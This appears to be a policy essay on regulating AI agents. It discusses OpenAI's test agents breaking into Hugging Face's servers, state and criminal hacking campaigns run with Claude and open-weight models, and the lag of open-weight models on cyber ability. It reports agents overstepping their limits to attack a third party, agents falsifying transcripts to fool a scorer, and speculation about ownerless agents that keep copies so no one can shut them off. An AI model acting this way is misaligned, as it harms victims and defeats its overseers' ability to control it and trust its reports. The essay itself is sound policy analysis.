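OpenAI's tests may fall into a deeper gap than the one Kwon and Casper describe. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment, in which a developer uses a system for useful work, from development, in which the developer is still building it. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. A company could therefore argue that a model under test is not yet in use, even while the model's agents are inside someone else's servers. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

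Kwon and Casper had noted that companies often run their internal systems with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than their products. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. It therefore supervised its customers' agents more closely than its own.

Switching the safeguards off made sense, because a developer can't measure what a model can do while safeguards are blocking it. Banning such tests would leave everyone less informed about dangerous models, so a law on containment would make more sense. After the break-in, OpenAI cut off outbound network access from its research environment and required stronger isolation for every agent in it. A regulator could have required both measures in advance, and could check for them fairly easily at the five to ten frontier firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan count.

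Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also avoids the main difficulty, because their rules would apply to the whole company, including work that never becomes a product. A rule that applies only to a firm's products can miss the most dangerous thing the firm does. Suppose that 60 per cent of the harm from a firm's agents comes from internal work and 40 per cent from its products. A rule that cuts the harm from products by 80 per cent would reduce the total by only 32 per cent, although a regulator would count the firm as fully covered.

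Older laws also apply to internal work, but they have their own limits. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, which makes a prosecution for intentional hacking unlikely. The AI Agent Accountability Act would help, since OpenAI certainly knew that its agents were running. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. That rule would be simpler, because the victim wouldn't have to show what anyone intended.

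### What investigators were able to do

Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, it could turn them off, whereas nobody could turn off every OpenClaw agent. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It missed one more version from the same family of models, which it did not find and shut down until 29 July.

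OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, received more than a thousand complete transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they wrote that they had disclosed any important removals. They looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the earlier warnings during training or OpenAI's response, so the evidence on who should have acted sooner comes mainly from the company itself.

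The records were not fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts to fool the scorer. All the changes they saw were small, but a regulator who relies on an agent's logs needs to know whether the agent could have edited them.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants future investigators to have much more access, so that they can run the models involved, interview staff, reconstruct incidents from full transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. A legislature could require a handful of large developers to provide all this, but it could hardly expect the same of someone running three agents on a rented server, who may have no staff and not know how the model was trained.

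Hugging Face relied on its own logs to piece together a timeline of about 17,600 events. For this work it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. It didn't use a leading commercial model because the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access.

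The episode shows the harm in refusing risky tasks to everyone until they prove they have a good reason, as a provider might if it copied Costa Rica's withholding scheme. A company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for help the way a shop can wait for a tax credit. Providers would have to approve likely victims in advance, and small organisations are the least likely to have applied.

Marcus complained on 26 September that the Trump administration had not opened an investigation. Four days later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). In mid-October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic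 and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand was more than 50 pages long, and the agency reportedly plans to question senior executives under oath.

The FTC's powers cover unfair and deceptive business practices. They are better suited to a company that misleads its customers or leaks their data than to one whose agents break into a third party's servers, so the agency may have a stronger case about the companies' promises than about the break-ins.

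At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents. He said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that developers must make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". If a court agreed that existing law imposes this duty, it would cover internal systems as well as released ones. Bonta said his office would determine whether OpenAI had failed in its responsibility, but he did not say that it had broken the law. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information.

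### Attacks that leave no report

People who worry most about small operators can answer that we know about these cases because large firms keep records and disclose them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, takes 21 incidents from reports that Anthropic published about its new models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic may have supplied seven times as many as OpenAI because it publishes more, rather than because its agents misbehave more often. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

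Hugging Face had excellent logs, but it learned who was responsible for the attack only because OpenAI found the same stolen credentials on its own side and called four days later to explain. If a criminal had run the agents with an open-weight model on his own machines, Hugging Face would have received no such call, and the attack would have entered the statistics with no operator identified, if it was counted at all.

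Incident databases therefore can't show whether large firms or small operators do more harm. Suppose large firms' agents cause 100 break-ins in a year and small operators' agents cause 400. If investigators identify the culprit in 80 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, the database will list 80 cases from large firms and 20 from small operators. Large firms will appear responsible for four-fifths of the break-ins, although their agents caused one-fifth.

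The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because outsiders seldom see what happens inside a laboratory, and until 2026 the laboratories had little reason to tell them. In MIT's overview of the AI Incident Database, only 2 per cent of reported incidents happened before a system's release. That figure is only a rough guide, since the overview covers all kinds of AI and a language model classified the reports, but internal systems probably cause a larger share of the problems.

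*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) tries to make such collections more useful by recording the mechanism behind each agent's failure. This can help engineers prevent further failures, but it doesn't correct for unreported cases. The paper cites NASA's warning that its own voluntary aviation safety reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common. Aviation is a favourable case because pilots have licences and airlines have records, whereas a small operator whose agent has done damage has a strong reason not to report it.

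Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that extends beyond frontier models, partly because so many agents now run outside the big companies. They are more worried by a laboratory demonstration in June, in which University of Toronto researchers used freely available models to power a self-spreading program, than by OpenAI's breach. Their judgement weighs a possible attack against a breach that happened. But wider reporting would at least give victims somewhere to record an attack when they don't know who was behind it, which a duty on developers cannot do.

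None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace passwords, but no one was hurt. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack lost momentum on 12 July because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs, and the others had found little that would help them cheat. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Someone who wanted to do damage would have had no reason to stop there and could have started new agents.

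## Criminals, states and open-weight models

A spy or an extortionist would ignore any duty to register agents or keep logs. If a government can't arrest such people, it has to work through the companies whose services they use, so it matters which models they choose.

### Spies with Claude accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected someone using its model Claude to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the detailed work.

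The operators deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company closed the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. No rule on deployers would have achieved this, because the group would have broken it.

Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so it can't tell whether the group carried on with another model. Most of the group's own programming connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools, and they could probably have connected a different model in the same way, though they might have had to accept a worse one. Even Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work. A weaker model would presumably have wasted more of their time.

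### Stolen access

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and broke into at least 14. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a state was behind it.

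The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. A separate study by Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. That gives some idea of the scale, but nobody knows how many other accounts Anthropic missed.

The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys. An API key is a password that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic could cancel a key once it noticed the misuse, but a thief with several keys could switch to the next. For a regulator, the main advantage of commercial accounts is that the provider knows who is paying. Stolen keys removed that advantage, because Anthropic's billing records identified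 the victim instead of the thief.

Attackers can take over privately run models too. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected model. An attacker's agent tried to use the decoy to plan break-ins. If the model had been real, its owner would have paid for the computing, and the attacker would have had no account for a provider to close. Only the owner could have cut off access, and the owner wouldn't have noticed that the model was open to strangers.

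These cases support the coverage argument in one respect. Anthropic found no misuse of its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying. Stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, or Anthropic may have failed to detect misuse. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

### Attacks with open-weight models

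Some attackers don't need Claude. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), a Chinese-speaking operator or small team ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. They broke into or took data from 10 of them, and reached more than a million member records at an American teachers' union. They used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 for 13 operations and two DeepSeek models for the other 12. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uncovered the campaign and judged with moderate confidence that it was gathering intelligence for China.

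If Z.ai, DeepSeek or another host was running the models, it could have closed the attackers' accounts. But losing one model would hardly have mattered, because the attackers were already switching to a stronger one when a target resisted. Z.ai and DeepSeek are Chinese companies, and if the attackers were working for the Chinese state, its regulators had little reason to intervene.

Unit 42 also investigated an operator who used DeepSeek to find targets and start attacks. The operator had set up four other Chinese models, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, so could have replaced DeepSeek almost at once. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* reports that researchers learned of the operation only because the operator had accidentally left a folder of files open to the internet. The operator had exchanged just ten messages with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly to test the connection, so even perfect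 monitoring at Anthropic would have revealed almost nothing.

Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign in which suspected Chinese state operators used DeepSeek's V4 Pro for the reasoning and Claude Code to carry out the commands. The targets included government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Anthropic might have been able to block the use of Claude Code, but many other programs can carry out a model's commands.

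Even a hosted model may not come from the supplier the customer chose. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. One of those customers, probably connected to the Chinese military, was tracking a person through surveillance footage. If the allegation is true, some people who thought they were using a Chinese model were using one that an American company controlled.

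Attackers therefore use both kinds of model, but these cases can't show which they use more. Anthropic constantly searches its own traffic, whereas researchers usually find attacks with open-weight models through a victim or through an attacker's mistake.

### How far behind open-weight models are

From January 2026, the best open-weight model performed, on average, about as well as the best closed model had four months earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index that combines results from many tests of general ability. The gap on the index averaged 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

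*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of hacking test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. In the second, models had to attack simulated networks from start to finish. The main example had 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert around 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025.

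| Measurement | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability, on a separate index | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and concerns a newer model, GLM-5.3. AISI saw the gap narrow from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. Epoch AI used different tests, so its later estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

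Even a short lag can leave open-weight models well behind in ability when closed models are improving quickly. AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps in ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it does not claim that open-weight models will match them on the same schedule. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at attacking software.

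AISI probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it didn't adapt its set-up to get the most out of them. It also warns that its results don't extend to other abilities, so they don't show how soon an open-weight model could help someone make a pathogen, where a single success might be enough for a disaster.

### What a few months buy

A rule's coverage of a dangerous ability can fall while its coverage of agent activity stays the same. Suppose only one company's model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and open-weight models are six months behind. For those six months, a rule on the company covers everyone with this ability, and hospitals can use the model to find and repair the flaws before attackers find them. Once an open-weight model catches up, the company still obeys the rule and handles as much agent activity as before, but its compliance no longer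 keeps the ability from attackers.

Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts in September 2025, before Claude Opus 4.5 existed. By June 2026 the group could have downloaded a model that matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks. Closing the accounts was still worthwhile because it stopped attacks in progress and gave the victims time to recover, but it could deny the group that level of ability for only about nine months.

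Such a model still needs a powerful server. Models small enough for a home computer take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that those that fit on a consumer graphics processor matched the general performance of frontier models within a year. If that pattern continues, an ability that only a few large firms have today may be widely available by the end of 2027. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

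The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones helps defenders only if they act during it, and sometimes they have no delay at all. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The model was already public, so its lag behind closed models gave Firefox's users no protection.

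### Money, skill and the target's defences

Running a capable agent is cheap on somebody else's hardware. AISI's longest attempts on its simulated networks cost about $85 each with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Shavell's man with $20,000 could pay for more than 400 such attempts with GLM-5.2 or nearly 17,000 with DeepSeek. But those prices are for hosted models, and to keep a host from watching him he would have to buy a powerful machine, accept a smaller model or steal access. Hardware costs are therefore a real obstacle to a lone operator, a minor one to a criminal group and hardly one to a state.

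Skill is harder to assess. Anthropic argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between governments and individuals, and the activist who got inside 14 organisations is good evidence of this. But several of the attackers were far from beginners. One student in the Chinese-speaking group had worked at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage in the DeepSeek case to attacks the operator carried out by hand. In the campaign against 19 organisations, someone had gathered inside information about one target before the agent started.

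Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks in that campaign without making them more complex. The evidence for this seems to me stronger than the evidence that an agent can turn a novice into an expert. But a competent person can now attack 19 organisations in two weeks, which is already a serious threat.

The target's defences also matter. GTG-1002 failed against most of its targets, the activist against as many as 28 of 42, and the attackers in the Unit 42 campaign against about 9 of 19. Most successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and out-of-date software, so ordinary precautions still help. Because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, its results may exaggerate what a model could do against a well-guarded company. However, someone who wants money can attack dozens of organisations and rob the careless ones, so good defences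 protect the organisation that has them much better than they protect the public.

### Agents that nobody runs

All these attackers are people, even if nobody can find them. Dean Ball, who proposed with Ramakrishnan that regulators focus on the largest developers, argues in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that some agents will eventually have no owner or operator. He expects them to pay for their own computing and keep copies with several hosts, so that no one can switch them off. He calls these agents "self-sovereign", a term he credits to the AI safety researcher Dawn Song.

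Ball's argument doesn't require agents to be conscious or to want freedom. An agent with a long-term objective has a reason to protect its money, computing and copies, because losing them would prevent it from reaching the objective. Businesses want agents that can work alone for long periods and obtain what they need, so developers have a commercial reason to build those abilities. Some people may also release such agents on purpose. Ball writes that he has met people, some with considerable resources, who told him they intend to. Deliberate release seems the most likely route, because no agent would have to escape from a laboratory first.

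There is no confirmed case so far. Ball himself points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not copy themselves or look for other computers to run on, and OpenAI could turn them off. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets and decided how to profit. Symantec's decoy attracted the closest thing to a self-supporting agent. The agent was instructed to run on other people's models for up to 100,000 steps without human approval and to install software that earns cryptocurrency. But a person wrote those instructions and presumably meant to collect the money.

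Ball calls ownerless agents inevitable, which goes further than his argument supports. They would have to keep paying for computing, and he admits he doesn't know whether many could earn enough to do so, through honest work or crime. If few could, they might be a nuisance that hosts can remove one at a time.

A deployer rule would have no one to bind in such a case. A person who deliberately released an agent was its deployer at that moment, and a court could punish him, but imprisoning him wouldn't stop the agent. If the agent had escaped from a company, the victims could sue the company, but the company might no longer be able to switch the agent off. A regulator could still give orders only to the firms that host the agent, handle its payments or receive its requests.

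### Identity checks by cloud companies

One remedy is to make cloud companies verify who rents their computers, at least those powerful enough to run a large model. Chan and colleagues' proposal to question customers with very large deployments would work similarly. An identity check would also help with ownerless agents, because a person or company would have to open the account and could be held responsible for it. The attackers in the campaign against 19 organisations used a server in the United States and another in Hong Kong, so an American rule might have covered part of their equipment.

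The main objection to identity checks is that the people they are meant to catch are good at using other people's identities. One criminal group in Anthropic's report produced accounts in bulk that passed identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic also says that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. An attacker with a stolen key doesn't face the check, because the key's owner has already passed it. Identity checks would therefore need to be combined with monitoring for sudden changes in account use, which would expose honest customers to more surveillance.

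### Limits on releasing weights

Another remedy is to stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts open-weight models with Claude, where Anthropic detected use that could have supported biological weapons development and banned the accounts. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a government has to act before release. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos argues that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities".

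In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' own. Hugging Face did rely on GLM 5.2 when it investigated the July break-in. *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, by Metz, describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real networks. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while Anthropic, which didn't sign the letter, sells access to closed ones.

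A more serious objection to a ban by any single government is that the leading open-weight models in these tests come from Chinese companies. An American or European ban would stop domestic developers from releasing such models, but attackers would keep downloading Chinese ones. A ban could work only if China joined in, which would require Beijing to restrain companies it has encouraged.

Ball objects that banning open weights wouldn't prevent ownerless agents, since he thinks they will appear whatever governments do. Even if he is right, a limit might delay them or reduce their number, and the delay would be valuable if defenders used it. American companies could also try to lengthen the delay by stopping rivals from copying their models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of such copying, though nobody has shown how much of their progress depends on it.

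### Stronger defences

The remaining remedy is to make targets harder to attack, which would work even against an agent without an owner. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour this. AISI supports the British government's advice to fix basic weaknesses and use AI for defence while closed models are still ahead. The experts Metz consulted expect more attacks soon, and then better defences.

The main objection is that attackers adapt faster than defenders. Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Anthropic's account of the Russian-speaking spies supports him, because the spies' agents automatically rebuilt tools that security products had detected. The organisations with the weakest defences tend to have the least money and the fewest specialists. A hospital that needs a year to replace an old scanner gains little from a warning of four to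 seven months.
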